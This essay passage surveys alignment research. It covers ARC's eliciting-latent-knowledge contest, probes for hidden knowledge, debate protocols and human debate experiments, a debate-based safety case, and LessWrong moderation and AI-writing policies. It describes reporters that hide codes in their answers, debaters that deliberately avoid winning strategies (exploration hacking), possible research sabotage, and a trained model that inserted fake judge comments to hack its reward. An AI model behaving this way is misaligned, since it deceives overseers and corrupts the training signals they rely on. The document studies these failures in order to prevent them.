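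One family of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening. If two videos look identical but the diamond is missing in one, the simulator gives the same answer to both, while the translator's answers differ. The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories a person would find believable, so its answers vary a great deal but aren't true. ARC had already listed this trick, so the best entries in the family received only an honourable mention.

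The largest group of winning entries asked the reporter for answers that would be useful to a second AI, such as one that must guess the predictor's internal state. Random stories wouldn't help it much, but a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. ARC gave only honourable mentions to entries that this simple code defeated. Better entries restricted the wording and checked that the answers agreed with one another. The breaker could defeat these only by assuming that the reporter could hide its code in believable details that nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon. ARC considered that a substantial extra assumption, so these entries won prizes.

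Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, instead proposed penalizing sudden changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until the movement fits between two frames of video. The translator's answers hardly change from one attempt to the next, but the simulator suddenly switches from reporting a theft to reporting that all is well. The penalty would catch the simulator, unless the predictor stores its knowledge in something like sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change with a large effect. In that case, the translator's answers would also change suddenly.

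ARC admitted that many of its judgments were fuzzy, that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it had no time to correct mistakes. One entrant had proposed training a model to generate the predictor's internal state from a question and its answer. To answer a new question, the developer would pick the answer that best explained the predictor's actual internal state. The entrant argued in the comments that none of the published counterexamples defeated this proposal.

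A reviewer from ARC reconstructed the proposal and found a counterexample, but the entrant replied that the reconstruction was wrong. The reviewer asked for pseudocode and tried again, guessing a type of model that the entrant considered the worst possible choice. The reviewer turned out to have been reading another of the entrant's submissions, and the right one named a suitable type of model on its first page. The reviewer called that version more promising than those with hidden codes, and offered only a sketch of a new counterexample.

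### Is the worst case a fair test?

ARC rejects a strategy if it fails in any plausible case, however unlikely. Christiano's main reason is that a method that works on today's models may stop working soon after AI systems outsmart people, leaving little time to find another. The standard also lets a researcher test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment, and thinking of a single bad case is easier than forecasting what a real network will do.

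In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano considers proposals to detect tampering by adding sensors or running new experiments. He imagines that the AI has secretly filled the room with tiny machines that can fake the result of almost any test, down to the sound of a cracking egg. He claims only that such failures are possible, and doesn't estimate how likely they are. Extra cameras would probably still be worth adding to a real vault.

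Shah asked Christiano when a failure story is good enough to make him abandon an algorithm. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until something proves it implausible. Shah had noticed that people raised a similar objection to one of Christiano's earlier methods years before he turned to an alternative. Christiano agreed that he had probably always been able to tell a story about how that method might fail. The rule therefore doesn't determine when to give up on an idea, and much depends on which failures the researcher expects to fix.

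Another commenter thought the worst-case standard excluded the most promising solutions. Many possible models always fit the training data, so a solution has to rely on some fact about how real models are built. A strategy that must work for every possible model can't use such facts.

ARC's own advice for practice is more forgiving. When a reader asked which penalties would really help, the answer was that the game isn't well suited to settling this. A developer could instead train many reporters with different penalties and data, and investigate if any of them reports tampering. If each of $k$ reporters has an independent chance $p$ of being honest, the chance that at least one is honest is

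$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With ten reporters and a one-in-five chance for each, that comes to about 89%. The real figure would probably be lower, because whatever leads one training run to produce the human simulator is likely to affect the others. Some reporters would also raise false alarms. Still, a method that fails the worst-case test on its own could be valuable in such a group.

In the 2021 report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the worst-case problem has a solution. After the contest, Xu put the chance at about one in three, and said ARC had mostly ruled out a simple trick but hadn't found any fundamental obstacle.

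### Reading knowledge out of real models

ARC continued its theoretical work, later publishing a paper on how to reason formally from the assumption that quantities are independent unless there is evidence otherwise, a problem it called central to its approach to ELK. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an algorithm that estimates a simple network's average output from its weights, more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. This is a precise result about what a network does, but it is far from a method for finding out what a network knows about the diamond in ELK's example.

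Other researchers took up the more practical question of whether existing models know things they don't say. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains the interest in this question by noting that the usual way to find out what a model knows is to ask it, and nobody can be sure this works. Many of the experiments use a probe, a small formula that reads an answer from the numbers inside the network while it runs. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews this work, including tests on "quirky" models in which simple probes could recover the correct answer even when the model's own answer was wrong. As an alternative, it proposes training a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows.

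*MechELK* (2026) combines several of these techniques. It locates the parts of a network that seem to hold a piece of knowledge, tests whether they affect the answer, and adjusts the network's activity to bring the knowledge out without changing its weights. It identified hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases in which the model's answer was wrong or evasive. In the remaining 21.7%, the model may not have known the answer, or the method may have missed it.

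In another set of experiments, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, 2025) trained three families of models to use a secret but deny knowing it. One model, for example, wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. They then tested whether various techniques helped an AI investigator guess the secret. In every setting, the most effective techniques involved writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting the model continue, which doesn't require looking inside the model.

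These results support ARC's premise that a model can contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal, but they don't show that anyone could recognise the direct translator in the vault. Cywiński and colleagues could score a guess because they had planted the secret, and a researcher needs to know the right answer to tell that a quirky model is wrong. A probe trained on questions people can answer is ambiguous in the same way as the reporter, because it may have found the model's representation of what is true or of what people would believe.

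The worst-case problem still appears to be open, and researchers still use ARC's terms. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from the difference between the direct translator and the human simulator. Its method is to train a language model on judgments from overseers of varying quality, tell the model the quality of each judgment, and then ask it to behave as if an ideal overseer were judging.

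Several people submitted versions of this idea for the prize in 2022. ARC's counterexample was a model that learns exactly how each grade of overseer produces its labels, but behaves badly when asked about a grade that never produced any. Developers could test part of this by leaving their best overseer's labels out of training and checking whether the model predicts them. They couldn't run the same check for the ideal overseer, because nobody has its labels.

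## Running the procedure: debate with human judges

ARC looks for failures on paper because imagining one bad case takes less time than running an experiment. Two of Christiano's earlier ideas, amplification and debate, can also be tested easily by experiment. In both, the AI answers questions or argues in ordinary language, so people can play its part before anyone trains a model.

### Amplification and the 2018 challenge

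Amplification repeatedly trains a model to imitate a person who has copies of the previous version as helpers. To judge a bridge design, for example, the person might ask one copy about the steel and another about the wind. With $H$ for the person and $A_n$ for the model after $n$ rounds, the forum post *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes the loop as

$$A_{n+1}=\mathrm{Distil}\big(\mathrm{Amplify}(H,A_n)\big)$$

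Christiano hoped to begin with helpers that had no harmful aims, and to combine them in ways that added ability without adding such aims.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) complained that the plan had "a lot of free variables". Whenever he raised an objection, Christiano's answer seemed to deal with it but worsen another difficulty, and Yudkowsky couldn't find one setting of all the variables that worked. He published the criticism with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs.

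Yudkowsky's main example was a problem he called "X-and-only-X". A developer can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, and can train an AI to write such programs. It's much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. Exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because the copy would have only the properties of the original. But Yudkowsky thought that imitating someone exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator, yet can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI able to copy people exactly would therefore be dangerously powerful, while a rougher copy could contain any flaw that people can't detect.

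Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible but said his plan didn't depend on it. A smarter overseer, built by amplification, would examine the weaker agent's thinking and notice unwanted side effects. Developers would also need ways to find situations where an agent was likely to do serious harm, or to prove that it wouldn't. He called both hard problems, and said that if either proved impossible he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. The critic had therefore found a real gap, since a reader who knew only the loop above wouldn't know that its safety depended on two further inventions.

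Part of the criticism applied to an older version of the proposal. Yudkowsky recalled a scheme that trained a million predictors and discarded the unfaithful ones, and he objected to the amount of computation it would need. Christiano answered that this had been one of three possible techniques, that he had since become pessimistic about it, and that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much.

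Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether many small contributions could add up to a deep idea. Yudkowsky imagined helpers who know arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then stop. He doubted that any number of them could invent an advanced method for training neural networks, unless they were following instructions they didn't understand. Christiano proposed to "actually run the experiment" once they agreed on a task that today's methods could attempt. A commenter who defended amplification expected good demonstrations within one or two years. When a reader asked two years later, the commenter reported reasonable progress, though much slower than hoped, on physics problems easier than Yudkowsky's example.

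### What the debate paper specified

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Two agents receive a question or a proposed action and take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true, useful information.

The judge has to check only a small part of the argument. Suppose a false conclusion rests on a million steps, one of them wrong. The honest debater identifies the half that contains the mistake, then the half of that half, and after 20 rounds ($2^{20}\approx 10^6$) the judge has a single step to check. The paper's abstract describes this advantage using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can alone settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions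 are quick to check. With perfect play, debate extends this to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with limited memory, however long it takes.

This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the wrong step. It describes perfect play but doesn't show that training would produce it. Judges must also work out what to do when a debater dodges a question or changes the meaning of a word, because the short description of the game doesn't cover these cases. An engineer could set up the game in many ways, and the safety claim might hold for only some of them.

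### People playing the AI systems

*Writeup* describes experiments that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics question debated it in front of someone who didn't. One debater was honest, and the other defended a clearly worse answer. The questions came from a book of short, tricky problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts.

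At first the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and the researchers planned to collect many verdicts from online workers, but the workers rushed. The researchers then tried smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters, but debates still didn't work reliably, even when the judges spent about an hour on them. So the researchers set a higher standard, under which a judge should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, and a dishonest answer should feel fundamentally harder to defend. This was also quicker to test than a small statistical advantage, and the researchers mostly tested it on themselves.

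Each time the honest debater lost, the researchers looked for the reason and changed the rules. The table combines their report with a later one, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020). Some of the openings a dishonest debater could use came up in actual debates, while others came from thinking through the new rules.

| Opening for a dishonest debater | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or steer away from the weak points | Both sides list claims and objections; the next round covers one disputed claim, and the last round decides the winner |
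| Use a phrase in two senses | Let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when the phrase first appeared |
| Make true claims that together mislead | Allow a round on whether the claims really support the answer |
| Exploit doubts about what counts as "true" | Ask which of two answers is better |
| Return to the same point forever | Charge part of the score for choosing the next topic |
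| Overstate certainty | Score the accuracy of the stated probabilities, not the number of wins |

The second row came from a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice alone does displace more water, but the tub would overflow only if the ice and air together displaced more, and they don't. The debater could switch between these two meanings of "the iceberg" depending on which step the honest side attacked, and the honest side had too little space to explain the switch.

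Cross-examination prevents this evasion because a saved copy of the debater has to choose a meaning without knowing which step the opponent will attack. An AI developer can save such a copy, but the human debaters had to go back to the earlier point and replay the debate, which required good faith on both sides.

A small calculation shows why the scoring rule matters. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says so, while the dishonest one puts it at 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead measured how strongly the outcome favours one set of probabilities over the other. The honest debater's average lead is then

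$$0.98\,\ln\frac{0.98}{0.9999}+0.02\,\ln\frac{0.02}{0.0001}\approx 0.086$$

It is positive because the overconfident debater loses far more on the rare false claim than it gains from all the small wins. An instruction to "reward the better debater" would fit both scoring rules.

The researchers also had to write instructions for judges. They told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies, so that a judge can accept whatever both sides agree on and rule against anyone caught lying. If honest play beats every dishonest strategy under these instructions, perfect play is honest. But a model in training starts far from perfect play, and Barnes and colleagues worried that judges following the instructions might not reward it for becoming slightly less dishonest.

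Cross-examination raised a similar doubt. In theory it extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems thought to be much larger. But the researchers suspected that the new game had no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither debater could do better by changing only its own. A debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with saved copies of itself, and the opponent and the copies are all the same model. The researchers compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players, in which partners lose unless they make the same move. Without an equilibrium, training might never settle on a strategy.

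### The flaw nobody can find

These rules left one problem unsolved. In a debate about water squirting from two pipes, Barnes played both sides. The dishonest side applied a real law of fluid flow and concluded that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was confident the conclusion was wrong, because it would allow a perpetual motion machine, but couldn't identify the faulty step.

Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can locate the mistake. Their simplest example uses a large number $N$, the product of two secret primes. A quick test proves that $N$ isn't prime without revealing its factors, which may be impractical to find. The dishonest debater claims that $N$ is prime and divides the possible values of the smaller factor into, say, 1,024 ranges that are equally likely to contain it. For each range, the debater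 claims that it contains no factor.

Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this but can only guess which, so the chance of choosing the right range is

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{10}=\tfrac{1}{1024}$$

whether the debaters get there in ten halvings or all at once. In the other 1,023 cases the judge sees a true claim, and the dishonest debater wins.

A judge can't reject every argument that is too long to check fully, because some honest arguments are that long too. A dishonest debater can respond to a long honest argument by insisting that it contains a mistake somewhere. When Barnes and Christiano drew up honest arguments for two physics questions, each had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 60 steps, and the doubts are independent, the judge should be only about 55% sure that all of them hold ($0.99^{60}\approx0.55$).

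The researchers don't think the prime number example would defeat debate in practice, since an honest debater could explain that factoring is hard. The physics examples worry them more. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. To do this, a debater picks a supporting claim that sounds relevant and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues for that claim in the same way, and repeats. Each round spreads the error across more claims.

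Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might require too much computation. In the human debates, researchers found that a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language, without making the judge suspicious. This would have been hard to learn from the 2018 proof. The evidence is narrow because the researchers wrote many of the arguments themselves and hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. One reader wondered whether the problem was specific to physics.

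Another reader suggested making both debaters write out their full arguments first, so that each could quote the other's unsupported passages. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down, and debate was supposed to handle much longer ones. Amplification has the same weakness, because a person may divide a question into parts that the helpers can't answer. Nobody can then tell a good division from a bad one without checking every part.

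### Making the prover find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes which side has to find a mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into a few smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one of the smaller claims, states whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that claim down the same way. Her reward depends on how far Bob's estimate is from the value the next level implies, and on whether she correctly said which way it was off. At the last level, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate.

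Suppose Alice claims that $N$ is prime and divides the 1,024 ranges into quarters, then divides one of those into quarters, and so on for five levels. Bob knows that a factor exists but not where, so he gives each quarter a 1/4 chance of containing it at the first level, 1/16 at the second, and 1/1024 at the last. Alice will almost certainly end up at a range with no factor. Under the old rules she would win there, but now she can show only that Bob's estimate was wrong by 1/1024, which earns her almost nothing.

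The protocol can also reject good arguments, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every part of an argument. The theorem therefore covers only stable arguments. If each smaller answer changes with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, so a lower $\rho$ means a more stable argument. When two thirds of the studies on a drug support it, the claim that most of them do has $\rho=4$. If 30 separate claims must all be true, $\rho$ is 30, because a single error that is equally likely to fall on any of them changes each claim with probability 1/30 but always overturns the conclusion.

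The main theorem has two halves. With $d$ the number of levels, an honest Alice who knows the answers and has a stable argument can expect a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever Bob does. And for every Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

where $\eta$ is an allowance for error that shrinks as Bob does more computing. A second theorem combines the halves. If Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as possible, then at equilibrium she answers more than a fraction $1-5\epsilon$ of questions correctly (here $\epsilon$ is a chosen error level).

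In the second theorem, if $\rho=4$, there are five levels and the target is 95% correct answers, then $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\eta=0.01/4^6$, or about 2.4 in a million. Alice must know the answers and have a stable argument for all but about that fraction of questions. The proof's limit on Bob's work contains the factor $1/\eta^2$, which is about 170 billion. This is an upper bound and real debaters may need far less, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues' statement that Bob needs effort "comparable" to Alice's allows for very large constants.

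The exact statement also made it possible to find a mistake that nobody could have caught in the sentence "a human judges which agent was more truthful". An earlier preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. The paper's last three authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects the definition.

The hope was that a judge could rely on any argument whose steps people understand, however long, but this failed in the human experiments. The new protocol lets a judge do this only for questions with sturdy arguments whose parts the AI can answer. It rejects correct answers that have only fragile arguments, which makes debate less useful but not less safe.

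### What training has to achieve

The theorems describe equilibria, and a developer has to get there by training. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what the developer would need to show. Their example is an AI research assistant inside an AI company, which might sabotage its work by producing false results. The case rests on four claims:

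1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from drifting above a set limit.
4. The company can tolerate that many errors.

The first claim fails if a debater avoids trying a winning strategy so that training can't reinforce it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Its reward would level off, and training would look complete. One proposed check is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, Alice probably wasn't avoiding a winning strategy. Buhl and colleagues have several such ideas but don't yet know how to get a reliable guarantee.

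To support the second claim, researchers need both human judgments that are right often enough and a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. For the fourth, the plan keeps one copy of the assistant from running any code. A second copy works in a data centre with no outside connection, and the company resets the data centre after each job of perhaps 12 hours. The plan also excludes questions about values. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case along these lines, but they have divided the vague worry that training might not work into separate problems that researchers can study.

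### Trained debaters

Earlier tests gave mixed results. In reading-comprehension experiments from 2022, short debates between people didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. A 2023 study found that debate helped judges when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) then reported that judges were more accurate when the models had been trained to debate.

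Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran the most informative test of training so far. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. One copy, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, criticised it. Alice's reward was the fraction $r$ of the judge's eight votes that went to her, and Bob's was $1-r$. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

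| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers supplied | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. Its larger benefit was keeping accuracy near the peak. Without Bob, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy fell, and Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge. About 90% of her solutions contained them 30% of the way through training.

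This result depended on a word limit, though the 2018 description mentions only "short statements". In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob won almost every time by writing longer and longer criticisms, which exploited the judge's tendency to favor longer arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, although they may also keep Bob from explaining a subtle error. Bob's instructions mattered much less. Bob nitpicked in the same way whether told to confirm correct solutions or to argue against Alice as strongly as possible, because the reward was the same.

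In a separate experiment, the researchers gave Bob the correct answers as a training signal. Bob learned to recognise wrong solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. Similarly, the honest physicists of 2019 often knew that an argument was wrong but couldn't convey this.

Other recent work suggests that the benefit depends on the setting. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues from the same year, in which solutions improved but the critic increasingly fooled the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beats one-sided advice only if the judge is capable enough. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first full trial of the prover–estimator protocol with trained language models. They report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the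 theory.

DeepMind's version would also have people design the rules, audit the results and revise the protocol instead of judging the debates. In a blog post about the experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they expect AI judges to score the debates, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. They also explain that a user would see only Alice's first answer, so Bob may lie as long as this makes Alice's answers better.

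## Asking for details in forum comments

DeepMind's test of debate needed a research team and many training runs. Most informal proposals are never tested experimentally, and reader comments are the only review they receive. Comments are sometimes enough, as when Shah's led Ngo to correct his essay on myopic training, or when Wentworth found an easy improvement to Turner's diamond reward. But someone has to ask a question the author can answer, and answering takes time.

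### One open choice at a time

An author who calls a plan safe is making a claim about a training procedure, so it seems fair to expect the author to describe the procedure. A critic can guess the missing details instead, as Byrnes did with Silver and Sutton's reward, but part of the criticism then applies to the guess. ARC's game had a sensible rule that let the builder leave a detail vague as long as they could make it precise on request. On a forum, readers make that request in a comment.

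Some requests for details are much easier to act on than others. The table uses comments on *Alignment first, intelligence later*, a LessWrong post about the AI company Softmax's approach.

| Reader's comment, condensed | What the author could write in reply |
|---|---|
| The post "feels very assertive" | Hard to tell; a softer tone might do |
| In what sense do biological systems stay aligned as they grow? | A definition of "aligned" and an example |
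| How could training in simulated environments produce an AI that follows our specification? | What the specification contributes to the reward, if anything |
| The AIs might come to see people as parasites on the larger group | How people appear in the environments and the reward |

The first two rows come from the same comment, so one reader can easily make both kinds of request at once.

When asked about specifications, the author agreed that the approach couldn't produce an AI that matches a fixed specification. The author said this was intentional, because any written account of goodness will fail in situations unlike those its writers had in mind. The author then asked the reader to assume that a safe agent must see itself as part of a larger whole and care about that whole, and to consider "how could I train such a model?"

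This was roughly what the reader had asked. In Hubinger's terms, the reply gave a goal but left the reader to work out the rationale. It did show that the specification had been left out deliberately, but the reader thought the wider argument probably wasn't worth having, and the exchange ended before anyone described a training procedure.

A narrower question might have been harder to deflect. For example, the commenter could have asked whether the simulated environments contain people, and whether their welfare counts towards the reward. One engineer could fill the environments with AI agents and reward the success of the group. Another could include simulated people and penalise any agent that harms them. Both would be training agents to care about a larger whole, but the first might get the outcome Hubinger warned about in 2020, where agents cooperate with each other but not with people.

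### The ban on Said Achmiz

Said Achmiz, who built an alternative site for reading LessWrong, often asked authors for definitions and examples, sometimes with just the word "Examples?" On 22 August 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, banned him for three years. Habryka explained the reasons at length in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025).

Habryka did not object to pointed questions. In a healthy mathematics department, he wrote, people ask a speaker how they got from "Lemma C" to the next step, even when they suspect a mistake. But he objected to the imbalance in effort, guessing that a satisfactory answer takes about five times as long to write as a critical comment. The critic can also leave at any point, while an author who stops replying looks unable to answer. A persistent commenter could therefore wear down almost any author, however good the post.

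He also objected to Achmiz's manner, so the ban was about more than asking for details. He thought the questions implied that authors had done something shameful, and that Achmiz denied the implication whenever anyone objected.

Achmiz wrote in 2020 that authors are always obliged to respond to simple requests for a definition or an example, and that readers should assume an author who doesn't respond is ignorant. He explained the same day that someone else could supply the answer, or the author could do so in later work. In 2023 he added that people should ignore comments they consider unproductive. In his reply to the ban, Achmiz pointed out that the tiresome questioner in Habryka's seminar asks things that are easily answered. He invited readers to look up all his requests for examples and count how many had been readily answered with a list. He gave no figure, but the count would be a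 good test of whether he was wasting authors' time or finding unsupported claims.

The fullest defence came from Achmiz's friend Zack M. Davis, who called the effort ratio logically irrelevant in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026). Davis argued that checking is often easier than producing, so any honest reader will ask questions that take more effort to answer than to ask. An author who wants the truth gains when a question exposes a flaw, and readers can downvote the bad questions.

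Asking for details in comments takes up the author's time, because somebody has to read each question and work out whether it's a bad one. But when a training detail is missing, the time needed to supply it is evidence of whether the author has worked it out. An author who has chosen a reward can state it in a line or two, so if the answer would take weeks, the author probably hasn't chosen one. Byrnes asked Silver only for pseudocode, which kept the author's share of the work small.

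### How much silence tells a reader

Davis also defended treating silence as evidence, since authors who can't answer a question are less likely to reply. That is correct, but the strength of the evidence depends on how often authors reply when they can. Suppose a fraction $h$ of authors have a good answer, and each of them gives it with probability $a$. When a question gets no answer, the chance that the author doesn't have one is

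$$\frac{1-h}{1-ha}$$

In a made-up example, half of authors asked about a missing detail have an answer, and 90% of those give it. Silence then raises the chance that an author has no answer from 50% to 91%. If authors get so many questions that they reply to only 20% of the ones they could answer, silence raises it to just 56%. A commenter who asks constantly therefore makes silence less informative, so they have a reason to save questions for the details on which safety depends.

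### Did the questions drive authors away?

There is less evidence than the size of the dispute suggests. In 2023, the moderator Raymond Arnold could recall seven complaints about Achmiz from non-moderators with at least 2,000 karma. One of these users said they had left because of Achmiz, and three or four others said they took part less because of behaviour like his. Eight users had banned him from commenting on their posts.

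Habryka had made a stronger claim in June 2025, when he guessed that Achmiz discouraged more than half of the authors who had published over ten posts that he commented on. He named several. Davis contacted one of them, the blogger Scott Alexander, who had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him. Alexander later said that he trusted Habryka's memory of a conversation they might have had in 2019. Another, Jacob Falkovich, had written in 2018 that his negative impression of Achmiz became positive once he learned Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Benjamin Hoffman's absence from the site had come up in private discussions of the ban, but he denied in *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* that conflict with Achmiz was a major reason for it.

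Davis found one unambiguous case, the writer Duncan Sabien, who had kept an essay off LessWrong because of Achmiz. Several other authors had said they found Achmiz unpleasant, and one said it would be good if he left. Habryka answered that he would have made the same decision without complaints, because he had seen enough of the comments himself. Comparing how often authors posted before and after Achmiz questioned them would provide better evidence.

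The burden on moderators is easier to document. By 2023 they had spent hundreds of hours on Achmiz and Sabien, according to Arnold's *Moderation notes re recent Said Duncan threads* (2023). Habryka lists four long threads, totaling about 190,000 words, about Achmiz's conduct or about authors' power to ban him. Achmiz replied that the moderators had started most such threads and kept them going.

One thread that both sides cite is about yeast. Hoffman had presented an explanation of yeast as an example of good teaching, and claimed that it would help a reader make hard cider from apples. Achmiz objected specifically to that claim, citing cider-making instructions which warned that naive methods give poor results. Habryka praised one of Achmiz's longer comments at the time, but in 2025 he said that Achmiz had refused to do much of the intellectual work in the same thread. Achmiz counted more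 than a dozen of his own comments there, totalling almost 6,000 words.

Davis thought it was enough to let authors ban a commenter from their own posts. Achmiz suggested an ignore function and separate areas with different standards of rigour. Habryka replied that ignoring Achmiz didn't work because other readers would still see an unanswered question. He also said that Achmiz had publicly criticised authors who banned him from their posts. At least one user announced in the comments on *Banning Said Achmiz* that they were leaving in protest at the site-wide ban.

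In 2023, Arnold thought that Achmiz's first couple of comments on a post were usually worthwhile, and that the harm came from the long arguments afterwards. That seems a reasonable guide for alignment proposals, although a strict limit on follow-up comments would miss some details. For example, joshc described the likely training data only after several rounds of questions. Several readers asked these questions, so nobody had to press the author alone.

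### Proposals written by machines

A language model can now write a proposal faster than a reader can work out what is missing from it. In July 2025 Arnold, who posts as Raemon, reported in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent, recursive process" they had discovered while talking to a language model. The posts generally looked AI-generated, and their evidence was usually a conversation in which the user had prompted the model to play an AI becoming aware. Arnold suspected that models were recommending that users publish on LessWrong.

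The editor Justis Mills wrote *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025) in response to a request for an article that would talk these users out of their beliefs. Its list of warning signs includes a new "framework for AI alignment, often involving evolution or recursion". A companion guide, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), by a writer who posts as eggsyntax, covers scientific claims more generally. In a comment, eggsyntax said a common fault is making fuzzy claims in imprecise terms that can't lead to any concrete prediction. An alignment framework with this fault would have no reward function for a critic to criticize.

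LessWrong's first rule on AI-assisted writing, from March 2025, required authors to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, or at least 40 minutes on a 2,000-word post, and to leave out anything they hadn't checked or didn't understand. First-time writers couldn't use AI text at all, according to a note in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025). Moderators enforced the rule fairly consistently on newcomers but very inconsistently on established users.

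LessWrong's March 2026 policy introduced labelled blocks for AI-written passages and defined what belongs in them. Text counts as AI output if a model wrote or substantially revised it, even if a person edited it afterwards. Text that a model only lightly edited doesn't count, and neither do arguments that an author developed with AI help and wrote up personally. Code is exempt, so an author could publish model-written pseudocode for a reward function without a label. An automated detector now rejects unlabelled AI text from established users as well as new ones.

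The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda objected that the definition seemed to cover several of his widely read posts, because he dictates a rough draft, has a model turn it into prose, and edits the result. Moderators replied that the four posts he linked were fine and had all scored zero on the detector. So in practice, the rule depends partly on whether the text sounds machine-written.

Preprint servers have come under the same pressure. SocArXiv, which hosts social science papers, stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Cohen (2026) says in *SocArXiv releases AI policy* that this was partly to relieve its moderators. arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science, threatens to suspend authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026), in *arXiv's one-strike rule on AI*, lists the signs arXiv looks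 for, such as references to papers that don't exist and a model's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv also limited each submitter to two new papers a month. A submitter can have at most three active submissions at a time. After a paper's fifth version, its authors can replace it only once a week.

These rules cover who wrote a text, how many papers someone has sent, and whether the references exist, but not whether the text describes a training procedure. An unlabelled AI-written post could fail LessWrong's detector even if it states its reward function in full, and a human-written post would pass without mentioning a reward at all.

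### Advice to authors

The guide by eggsyntax recommends three steps:

1. Ask a leading model that has no memory of the project to criticise it, without revealing who wrote it, because models tend to validate a user's own work.
2. State a specific, measurable hypothesis, publish its predictions in advance, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the tests, and only then ask people for feedback.

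A commenter objected that science doesn't require the second step, since researchers also build equipment, explain old results and leave experiments to others. The commenter would rather ask whether an author knows the state of the field and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other researchers. eggsyntax accepted most of this but worried that people who had fooled themselves would use any exception as an excuse.

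The objection matters for alignment because ARC's theoretical work would also fail the second step. An alignment author who hasn't run an experiment could instead describe the procedure precisely enough for someone to construct a counterexample. That is a lower standard than running the procedure, but a vague framework still wouldn't meet it.

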